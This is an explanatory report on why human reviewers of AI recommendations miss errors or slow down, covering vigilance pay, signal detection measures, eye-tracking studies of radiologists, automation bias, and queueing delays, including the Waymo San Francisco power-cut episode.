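Rare errors also make careful work less rewarding. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as AI becomes more reliable. A company might then sensibly delay using better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps reviewers engaged, or do without human review and accept occasional failures.

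*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out the assumptions in a more general version of the model. Careful checking takes effort, which the employer cannot observe. Pay depends on whether the final output is correct. The reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong and how much checking helps, and chooses the level of effort that best balances pay against the burden of checking. A reviewer who makes no effort submits the AI's output unchanged.

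Suppose the effort of a careful check is worth 50 cents to a reviewer, and a check catches 80% of errors. For a reviewer who cares only about money and effort, the bonus for a correct output has to be at least:

Smallest bonus = cost of a check / (AI's error rate × share of errors that a check catches)

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the bonus is $0.50 / (0.05 × 0.8), or $12.50. At an error rate of 1% it is $62.50, and at 0.1% it is $625. The employer pays the bonus in nearly every case, because nearly every output is correct whether or not anyone checked it.

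Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy, including random spot checks and payments for agreeing with other reviewers, avoids the problem. More complicated rules can make the necessary pay grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

The proposed remedy is a bonus for catching errors that the employer has planted. If 2% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of $31.25 for each one caught makes a check worthwhile, because the expected bonus per check is 0.02 × 0.8 × $31.25, or 50 cents. The average cost to the employer is also 50 cents a case, however reliable the AI becomes. The remedy works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted error without doing the check.

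However, the model leaves out false rejections, because it assumes that effort never turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the benefits office, a reviewer could collect every bonus by rejecting every recommendation, so the scheme would also have to penalise false rejections. Otherwise it might lower the reviewer's threshold for rejecting without improving sensitivity. Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations that assumed how people respond to pay, so the results don't show how real reviewers would behave.

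There is some evidence that people make less effort when AI is good. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help, and found that they made less effort when the AI was better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people tried less hard when the AI gave a confident prediction. Neither result shows that the cost of motivating people rises as steeply as in the model. Many reviewers also care about claimants or take pride in their work, although Wharton doubts that professional norms alone can keep reviewers attentive when AI rarely fails.

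Making checks easier may be cheaper than raising pay. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or simpler. If showing the payslips on the review screen cut the effort of a check from 50 cents to 10, the smallest accuracy bonus at a 5% error rate would fall from $12.50 to $2.50. It could also raise sensitivity by giving reviewers better evidence.

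### Unfair recommendations

Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection theory also applies to unfair outputs, as long as someone chooses a standard of fairness. Without a standard, nobody can say whether an objection to an output is a hit or a false rejection.

Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of an AI system that selects job candidates for interview. It invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer's objection is a hit if the standard requires at least 80%, but a false rejection if it requires only 70%. One more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal, so such small numbers may be weak evidence of how the system treats women in general.

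Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the organisation that uses the system must accept the fairness standard chosen by the company that supplies it. If the two disagree, a reviewer may seem unable to detect unfairness when the real fault is that nobody has settled which standard applies, and more training would not fix that.

### What can distort the measures

The benefits office can calculate H and F only for cases whose right answer it knows from an audit or from seeded errors. If the auditors mistake a wrong recommendation for a right one, a reviewer who rejects it will seem to have made a false rejection, and the reviewer's measured sensitivity will be too low.

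Small numbers of cases make the estimates unstable. The trainees' 100 wrong and 100 right cases are enough to show that B has better sensitivity than C, because the difference in d' is 0.80, with a margin of error of about 0.6 at 95% confidence. With only 20 cases of each kind, the margin would be about 1.4, and the manager could not tell whether the two trainees really differed.

A perfect score causes another problem, because z(1) is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a correction that adds half a case to the number of errors caught and one to the total number of errors. It likewise adds half a case to the number of false rejections and one to the total number of right recommendations. With this correction, a reviewer who catches all five errors in a short test and wrongly rejects one of 20 right recommendations has a d' of 2.85. Catching four of the five would lower it to 2.14. A difference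 of one case should not change anyone's training plan, so the office should combine results from several tests.

The usual formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong recommendations. If some errors are obvious and others subtle, the evidence for wrong recommendations varies more, and a change in threshold alone can alter d'. For example, if that evidence varies one and a half times as much, a stricter threshold could raise the measured d' from 1.33 to 1.67 with no improvement in the reviewer's ability. The office can check for this by asking reviewers how sure they are of each decision, calculating H and F at several levels of certainty, and seeing whether d' stays the same.

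Lapses of attention can change both measures. If A examined only half the cases and approved the rest unread, A's catch rate would fall to 30% and the false rejection rate to 10%. d' would then fall from 1.10 to 0.76, and c would rise from 0.29 to 0.90. A would seem less able and more reluctant to reject, although A judged the examined cases the same way as before. The manager would need the log of opened documents to find out that A had skipped the others.

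## When a reviewer misses an error, did looking, recognition or the AI's advice fail?

A reviewer at the benefits office who misses the error may have overlooked the line about the one-off payment, read it without seeing why it mattered, or understood it and then deferred to the AI. A log of opened documents can't distinguish these cases. The first might call for a clearer layout, the second for training, and the third for a change in how the office presents the AI's recommendation. Researchers separate these failures by tracking where people look, and by comparing their judgement before and after they see the AI's advice.

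### Search, recognition and decision errors

An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eyes and uses the reflection to calculate where on the screen a person is looking. The eyes rest briefly on one spot, then jump to another. In the late 1970s, Kundel and Nodine used recordings of these movements to study why radiologists miss lung nodules, small lumps that can be cancer, on chest X-rays. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how the two researchers sorted the misses. The last column of the table adds an equivalent for the benefits office.

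| Kind of miss | Gaze record | Share of misses | Equivalent in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | The radiologist never looked at the nodule | About 30% | The reviewer never looks at the line about the one-off payment |
| Recognition error | The radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% | The reviewer glances at the line and notices nothing unusual |
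| Decision error | The radiologist looked at it for longer, then dismissed it | About 45% | The reviewer studies the line and wrongly concludes that the payment is regular |

The radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. Advice to search more thoroughly could therefore have prevented at most about 30% of the misses.

The 600-millisecond cut-off rests on the assumption that a radiologist who looks for longer has probably noticed something and is deciding what it is. A shorter glance may be too brief to pick out a nodule from the ribs and blood vessels around it. A follow-up study by Carmody, Nodine and Kundel gave this some support, finding that looking for more than 300 milliseconds did not improve recognition any further but did make decisions more accurate.

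Recognition errors and decision errors both belong to the recognising stage, because in both the radiologist never concluded that there was a nodule to report. An eye tracker cannot detect a failure at the rejecting stage. A reviewer who studies the payslip, sees the mistake and approves anyway for fear of a supervisor may leave the same gaze record as one who misunderstands the payslip.

### Problems with a single cut-off

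Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) object in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* that one cut-off cannot be right for every target, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Some researchers have used a cut-off of 1,000 milliseconds instead of 600, and the choice can change the diagnosis. Suppose the benefits office tracks its reviewers' eyes, and the reviewers miss 20 seeded errors. They never look at six of the errors, and they look at five for 400 milliseconds, five for 800 milliseconds and four for two seconds.

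| Cut-off | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 milliseconds | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 1,000 milliseconds | 6 | 10 | 4 |

With the shorter cut-off, the manager would conclude that reviewers mostly notice the evidence but misjudge it, and might clarify the rules on irregular income. With the longer cut-off, the manager would conclude that reviewers mostly fail to notice the evidence, and might highlight unusual payments.

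A long look doesn't prove that someone recognised the target. Brunyé and colleagues point out that people also look longer when they are unsure what they are seeing. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists spent more time on harmless spots they wrongly reported than on real nodules they found.

Another way to tell recognition errors from decision errors is to ask people to think aloud. When Berbaum and colleagues had radiologists describe their search as they read chest X-rays, fewer misses were decision errors than the cut-off had implied. But the radiologists also missed less when they talked, so thinking aloud changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

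The distinction between recognition and decision errors may be artificial. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, report that Cain and colleagues used thousands of recorded searches on simple displays to derive the cut-off in looking time that separates the two. Their cut-off was about a quarter of the usual value, and the data showed no clear break between the two kinds of error. The data better fit a description in which people gather evidence for as long as they look at an item, until they have enough to decide. On this account, a brief glance and a long look that ends in dismissal differ only in degree.

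The number of search errors is more dependable because it doesn't change with the time cut-off, but it does depend on how close to the target a look must be to count. Kundel and Nodine counted any look within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is about three centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. That distance covers several lines of a payslip, so the same rule would count a reviewer as having looked at the important line when they had read only the line above it. The office would need a smaller zone or larger print.

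### How the shares change with the task

The split of 30%, 25% and 45% applies to one task. Williams and Drew report quite different patterns for other tasks, as do Adamo and colleagues (last row of the table).

| Task | Pattern of misses |
|---|---|
| Lung nodules on chest X-rays | Decision errors are the most common |
| Lung nodules on CT scans, which show the chest in many thin slices | Relatively few decision errors |
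| Growths in a simulated flight through the colon | Mostly recognition errors, almost no search errors |
| Tiny calcium deposits on layered breast images | Search and recognition errors about equally |
| Masses on the same breast images | Mostly recognition errors |
| A second target in a simple display of letters | People never look at about half of the missed targets |

The flight through the colon brings each part of the surface past the viewer, which probably explains the near absence of search errors. An office could similarly show reviewers each document in turn. That would make it harder to overlook a payslip entirely, but reviewers could still miss the important line on it.

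Experts spent less time looking at nodules than trainees did, and more of their misses counted as recognition errors. Experts may overlook things more often, or they may only decide faster than a fixed cut-off allows. A manager using the method should therefore measure the office's own cases and compare reviewers with similar experience.

### Checking circuit boards after a robot

People can also look at the right place for the usual time and take in less. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot arm called Panda had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects the robot had supposedly found. The researchers had prepared the marks, and the robot had moved over some boards without inspecting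 them.

Students who worked alone and students who worked after a robot saw the same 320 pictures, in four blocks of 80 with 24 defects in each block. The robot marked the defects perfectly in the first three blocks but left five unmarked in the last. The students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of these five, compared with 3.30 for those who worked after the robot.

Cymek and colleagues tracked the students' mouse movements rather than their eyes. They blurred each picture except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, and recorded which areas the student uncovered and for how long. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, and their time per picture fell from about 19 seconds at first to about 11 seconds by the end. They also gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt. By these measures, the students who followed the robot worked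 as hard as the others.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students kept up their search routine but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They call this looking but not seeing, and cite a study in which most pilots checked a cockpit display but did not notice that the active flight mode was wrong for the situation.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Cymek and colleagues tested for differences in area and time only in the first three blocks, although the five unmarked defects were in the fourth. The difference in defects found is also uncertain. It reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if one assumes beforehand that the robot could not have helped. Without that assumption, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% or 7% of the time.

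Alternatively, the students who followed the robot may have needed stronger evidence before marking a defect themselves, because they had seen 240 pictures without an unmarked defect. This would be a change of threshold, as in other searches for rare targets, rather than a loss of attention. Comparing how often the two groups marked harmless spots would help decide between the explanations.

### Eye tracking with AI marks on medical images

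Marks from an AI system can also make people look more carefully. In a pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes drawn around suspected nodules, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers placed the boxes to imitate an AI system that marks 80% of nodules and leaves 80% of healthy images unmarked.

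When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs. Each radiologist found more of these nodules with the boxes than without them. Matsumoto and colleagues describe an earlier study of mammograms in which readers with AI support also looked longer at suspicious areas but covered less of the breast.

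The radiologists reacted differently when the AI missed a nodule. On 12 images with an unmarked nodule and no misleading box, two of them did slightly better with the AI display than without it. The third dropped from eight correct answers without the display to two with it. This radiologist agreed with the display on 95% of all images, was the fastest, and covered only about half of the lungs even on images with a correct box. An average over the three would have hidden that one reader was searching too little. But 12 images are very few, and all three radiologists read the images with boxes first, so practice may have affected the comparison.

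A larger study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), focused on cases where the AI was wrong. It tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then reassessed them six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

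Their eye movements changed much less. On these cases, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. A change that small seems unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections, which suggests that much of the failure came after looking. However, these rates cover whole images, so they do not show whether a reader looked at the cancer itself.

Readers also raised fewer false alarms on healthy images that the AI had wrongly marked, with correct answers rising from 21% to 39%. A higher threshold for calling women back in the second round would explain both changes, so the AI's failure to mark the missed cancers may not be the only reason readers missed them.

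### Judgement before and after the AI's advice

To find out more directly whether the advice caused a miss, researchers can record what people think before they see it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, did this with 48 people in Germany: 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with the sound wave shown on screen, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

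The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had set its recommendations themselves. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the recommendation and could listen again before giving a final answer.

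As the AI got worse, the average accuracy of the final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice, the accuracy of the unaided answers did not change significantly. In the first block, people with AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 90% of the time. From the second block onwards, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people answering unaided. They must therefore have overruled some of the AI's mistakes.

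The gap between first and final answers is the main evidence that the problem was how people used the advice. Each person judged the same recording twice within a short time. If the participants had lacked the skill to recognise a heart murmur, or had grown tired, their first answers should have become worse too. Instead, some of them reached the right answer and then changed it after seeing a wrong recommendation.

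Few people realised that the AI was getting worse. After the experiment, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned its declining reliability unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. On a five-point scale, average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. People's confidence in their own answers fell by a similar amount. In the group that answered first, confidence fell even for unaided answers, which were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when people disagreed with the AI, they doubted themselves rather than the AI.

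Several features of the experiment make the results less certain:

- Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so the effect of the AI's decline cannot be fully separated from the effect of time. The steady first answers make tiredness an unlikely explanation for the lower accuracy, but people may have become more willing to give way as the session went on.
- In the last block, the mismatch between sound and picture coincided with the AI's complete failure. The mismatch was also present when people gave their first answers, which stayed about as accurate as before, but it may have made them less sure and so easier to sway.
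- Only the 24 people who answered first supplied unaided judgements. Nobody knows how the others would have done without the AI.
- No group answered twice without seeing any advice. Some people might have changed a right answer merely because they had a second chance.

An AI that is always wrong is also unusual. A participant who noticed could have scored 100% in the last block by choosing the opposite of every recommendation. A real system is more likely to become slightly worse, or worse for certain patients, which could be harder to notice.

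### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think a case through for themselves. People who see the AI's recommendation first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. Answering first is meant to get them to weigh the evidence beforehand, so that they treat the recommendation as one more piece of it.

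In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Given how much individual scores varied, the true difference could be anywhere from 27 points in favour of seeing the recommendation first to two points in favour of answering first, so a large benefit from answering first is unlikely under these conditions. The result may not apply to reviewers who are trained to use their first answer as a check on the AI, or who have more information about each case.

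Even so, first answers help find faults. Suppose the reviewers at the benefits office judge 100 past claims that the AI got wrong. They record their own decision from the documents, then see the AI's recommendation and make a final decision.

| Own decision before the recommendation | Final decision | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39 |
| Right | Wrong | 29 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 |
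| Wrong | Wrong | 30 |

The reviewers catch 41 errors and miss 59. In 30 of the 59 misses they never had the right answer, so better documents or training might help. In the other 29 they had the right answer but abandoned it, so even perfect training on benefit rules might do little.

The reviewers may have given up right answers because the recommendation convinced them, or because they still disagreed but did not want to overrule it. The first is a failure to recognise the error, and the second is a failure to reject it. To tell them apart, the office could ask reviewers to estimate how likely the claimant is to be entitled to support, separately from the decision they submit.

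Reviewers can also say why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed their classification, they said it was sometimes because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Such answers are easy to collect, but people may not know or admit their real reasons.

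### Wrong suggestions and experience

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), showed that wrong advice can strongly affect specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

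| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions but very differently with wrong ones. The office therefore could not have told from cases with correct suggestions who was able to work without help.

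The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment cannot show how many of the wrong ratings would have been right without one. An inexperienced radiologist who scored 19.8% with wrong suggestions might have scored 75% or 50% without any. Schlicker and colleagues did record unaided first answers, but for heart sounds. Sánchez also notes that 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is far more than expected from a system in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

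Experience protected people more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans in which the AI sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

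These results show that knowledge of a task and the use of advice aren't strictly separate. People who know a task well have better grounds for rejecting a wrong suggestion, so training on the task might reduce both kinds of miss. General training about AI may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received none. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course reduced the effect.

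### Wrong belief updating or missing knowledge

Economists approach the same problem by asking how a person's beliefs ought to change after receiving advice. Their standard is Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. A simplified version of a model by the economist Grether adds a weight, w, for how strongly the person responds:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × (strength of the advice)^w

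Suppose a reviewer has read the documents and thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that a claimant is entitled to support. The AI recommends refusal. Given what the reviewer already knows, the AI is nine times as likely to recommend refusal if the claimant is not entitled as if the claimant is entitled. If the reviewer gives the advice its proper weight under Bayes' rule (w = 1), the odds become 3 to 1 against the claimant, a 75% probability that refusal is right. If the reviewer gives the advice half its proper weight (w = 0.5), the probability is 50%. At one and a half times the proper weight (w = 1.5), it is 90%. Economists call giving the advice too little weight "automation neglect" and giving it too much "automation bias".

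*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

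The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history did. This comparison separates a lack of information from a failure to use it. The radiologists could use additional evidence, since the clinical history helped them. The AI's predictions also contained useful information, but the radiologists did not combine it properly with their own. AI assistance reduced their accuracy in some situations, particularly when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident, whereas someone who followed Bayes' rule and understood the AI would not, on average, do worse with more information.

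Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own judgement although both came partly from the same X-ray. Treating them as independent counts the same evidence twice, which can do harm. Giving the AI too little weight would not have made it harmful on its own, because a person who moves only part of the way in the right direction still improves.

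The benefits office could have the same problem. Suppose a reviewer sees only the monthly income figure that the AI calculated, and thinks the odds are 2 to 1 that the claimant earns too much. The AI recommends refusal based on the same figure. If the reviewer treats the recommendation as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by nine, they rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%. But the recommendation adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 67%. The reviewer might therefore approve the refusal without opening the payslips, when a probability of 67% would be a good reason to check them. Telling reviewers which documents the AI used could help correct this mistake.

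Agarwal and colleagues leave open why the radiologists made these mistakes. The radiologists may have been bad at combining probabilities, or may have reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment, also found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight when revising their beliefs.

This can be consistent with the experiments in which people followed wrong advice too readily. Those experiments measured what happened when the advice was wrong, and even someone who gives a good AI the right weight will sometimes follow its mistakes. Suppose a physician in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment was right about 80% of the time unaided and believed that the AI was right 96% of the time. If the two disagreed, and their errors were independent, the odds in favour of the AI would be (0.96 × 0.2) / (0.04 × 0.8), or 6 to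 1, so it would be sensible to defer to the AI. Once the AI was right only half the time, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of the physician.

On this reading, the participants' mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure. They had little chance to correct it, because the published procedure includes no feedback on whether an answer was right. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and suppliers, who can monitor a system across many patients, may be better able to detect a decline in its performance. If the AI at the benefits office made more mistakes after an update, a warning with its current error rate might prevent more missed errors than a course on payslips.

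Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, most cases would be best left either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Their AI system dates from 2019, so the best division of cases would probably differ with a current one. An office that must have a person decide every claim could not use the AI alone, but it could withhold the recommendation when the AI is uncertain. Showing the recommendation after the reviewer has answered would not have the same effect, since the physicians who answered first still followed wrong advice.

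## Where does the time go when review is too slow?

A reviewer can recognise an error, reject the recommendation and still be too late to help the claimant. The time a reviewer spends on a case can be a tiny part of the delay, so telling reviewers to work faster may do little to shorten it. To find where the rest of the time went, the manager of the benefits office needs to know when the case moved from each step to the next.

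### Splitting up the delay of one case

Suppose that at 8:40 one morning the AI wrongly recommends refusing a claim. A reviewer rejects the recommendation, a supervisor confirms the rejection, and the payment program pays the claimant at noon the next day, 27 hours and 20 minutes after the recommendation.

| Part of the delay | Starts when | Ends when | Times | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before routing | The AI makes the recommendation | The case enters the reviewers' queue | 8:40 to 9:00 | 20 minutes |
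| Waiting | The case enters the queue | A reviewer opens it | 9:00 to 9:19 | 19 minutes |
| Active review | The reviewer opens it | The reviewer decides | 9:19 to 9:20 | 1 minute |
| Escalation | The reviewer decides | The supervisor confirms the rejection | 9:20 to 16:30 | 7 hours 10 minutes |
| Execution | The supervisor confirms the rejection | The payment program pays | 16:30 to 12:00 the next day | 19 hours 30 minutes |

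Even if a reviewer had rejected the recommendation at 8:41, the claimant would have received the money no sooner. The supervisor confirms rejections once a day at 16:30, and the payment program collects its instructions once a day at noon. If the supervisor confirmed rejections at 11:30 instead, the money would arrive a day earlier.

Measuring the five parts separately requires six timestamps. An office that records only the times of the recommendation and the payment can calculate the total time but not how long each part took.

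### Process mining

A single case may be unusual, but process mining reconstructs the paths of many cases from an event log, a file in which each line records a case number, a step, a time and usually the person who did the work. The software groups the lines by case, sorts them by time, and counts how often each step follows another and how much time passes between them. The paths it finds can differ from the official procedure. For example, the office's flow chart might send every rejection from the reviewer to the supervisor and then to the payment program, while the log shows that a third of them go back to the reviewer because a form is missing and join the queue again.

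*Why am I Waiting?* (Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues, 2022) also estimates why each case waited. Its method uses three timestamps for every step: when the case became ready for it, when someone started it and when they finished. If the log doesn't show when the case became ready, the method infers this from the end of the preceding step. It then assigns each stretch of waiting to one of five causes.

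| Cause | What happened during the wait | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | Cases collected until someone handled them as a group | The supervisor saves up the day's rejections |
| Contention | The person was busy with cases that had become ready earlier | The reviewer is working through the queue |
| Prioritisation | The person was busy with cases that had become ready later | Urgent claims jump the queue |
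| Unavailability | The person was off duty | A case arrives after the last shift |
| Other factors | None of the above | The reviewer needs a letter from an employer |

Where causes overlap, the method counts only the one highest in the table, so the parts add up to the total wait.

Lashkevich and colleagues applied this to a factory's log of 225 cases. Work was in progress for only 6.8% of the time, and the rest was waiting. Unavailability accounted for 57% of the waiting and contention for 4%. Eliminating the waits due to unavailability would have raised the working share to 14.6%, while eliminating those due to contention would have raised it to about 7.1%. Longer opening hours might therefore have helped this factory far more than shorter queues.

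Nobody knew the true causes in the factory, so Lashkevich and colleagues also tested the method on 32 simulated logs with known causes built in. The method found all of these causes, but 17% of the causes it reported were false. About half of the false ones were periods of unavailability. The method infers working hours from when people were active, so someone with little to do can look absent. The factory's figure of 57% may be too high for the same reason.

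The method leaves out any wait before the first recorded step, which at the benefits office could include the whole delay before routing. It also assumes that people work on one case at a time.

Some review work leaves no record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined changes that AI agents had proposed to popular open-source software projects, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. It notes that maintainers may have inspected some of these without leaving a comment. For such a change, the project's records can't show whether it sat untouched for two days or someone spent those days studying it.

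### How queues grow

When the log shows that most of the delay is waiting for a reviewer, some simple mathematics can help explain why. Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, relates the number of cases in a process to the time they spend there:

average number of cases in the process = average arrivals per hour × average hours that a case spends there

A manager can estimate how long cases take from two counts, without following individual cases. If 50 cases arrive every hour and the manager usually finds five waiting or under review, a case takes 5/50 of an hour on average, or six minutes. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for almost any process in which the number of unfinished cases isn't steadily growing or shrinking, whatever order people take them in.

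Predicting the delay from the reviewers' capacity takes stronger assumptions. The simplest formula is:

average time per case = 1 / (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)

The result is in hours and includes the time spent on the review itself. The formula assumes that a single reviewer is always on duty, that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow a particular distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The reviewer must also be able to finish cases faster than they arrive, on average, and conditions must stay the same long enough for the queue to settle.

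Suppose the benefits office can review 60 cases an hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time per case | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 60 minutes | 59 |

When the number of cases arriving rises 14%, from 50 to 57 an hour, the average time more than triples. Cases arrive unevenly, so a queue sometimes forms even when reviewers have time to spare on average. They soon catch up at 50 cases an hour, but at 57 they have room for only three more an hour, and the next busy spell starts before they have cleared the queue.

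These figures depend on the assumptions. If two reviewers shared a queue and each handled 30 cases an hour, a case would take about 6.5 minutes, including the wait, at 50 arrivals an hour and 20.5 minutes at 57, so the formula is close enough for them. If a single reviewer spent exactly one minute on every case, the averages would drop to 3.5 and 10.5 minutes. At 57 arrivals an hour, the average wait also takes more than a working day to reach its long-run level, so waits would usually be shorter than in the table on a day that starts with an empty queue.

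The formula shows that sending all 1,000 recommendations to reviewers would overload the office. Over a 16-hour day, 62.5 cases would arrive each hour, 2.5 more than the office can handle, so the queue would reach 40 by the end of the day. Fixing the routing stage would delay cases at the next stage unless the office also added reviewing time.

The manager can work out the delay from a sudden surge by counting cases. If 120 cases an hour arrive for two hours and reviewers handle 60 an hour, they end up with a backlog of 120. The last case in the queue waits two hours. Once arrivals return to 50 an hour, reviewers can work through the backlog at ten cases an hour, so clearing it takes 12 hours. An extra reviewer who handled 30 cases an hour would cut this to three hours. The reviewers' speed never changed, so the fault lies in the arrivals or the staffing.

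### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to its California regulator. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and the remote assistants who answer them fell behind. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

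Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Waymo says some of these stops were due to traffic or other drivers, not dark traffic lights. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes.

The queue formula would not have predicted this, because it assumes that cases arrive independently. In a power cut, hundreds of cars send requests for the same reason at about the same time. Congestion from the waiting cars may also have led to further stops. The benefits office could face a similar surge if a change in the rules on part-time income made the AI uncertain about thousands of claims in one morning.

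Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having problems. At a city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too optimistic.

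In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that the company may also have answered requests in the wrong order. Some of the stationary cars were blocking others, so a poor order could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He was speculating, before Waymo had published its account.

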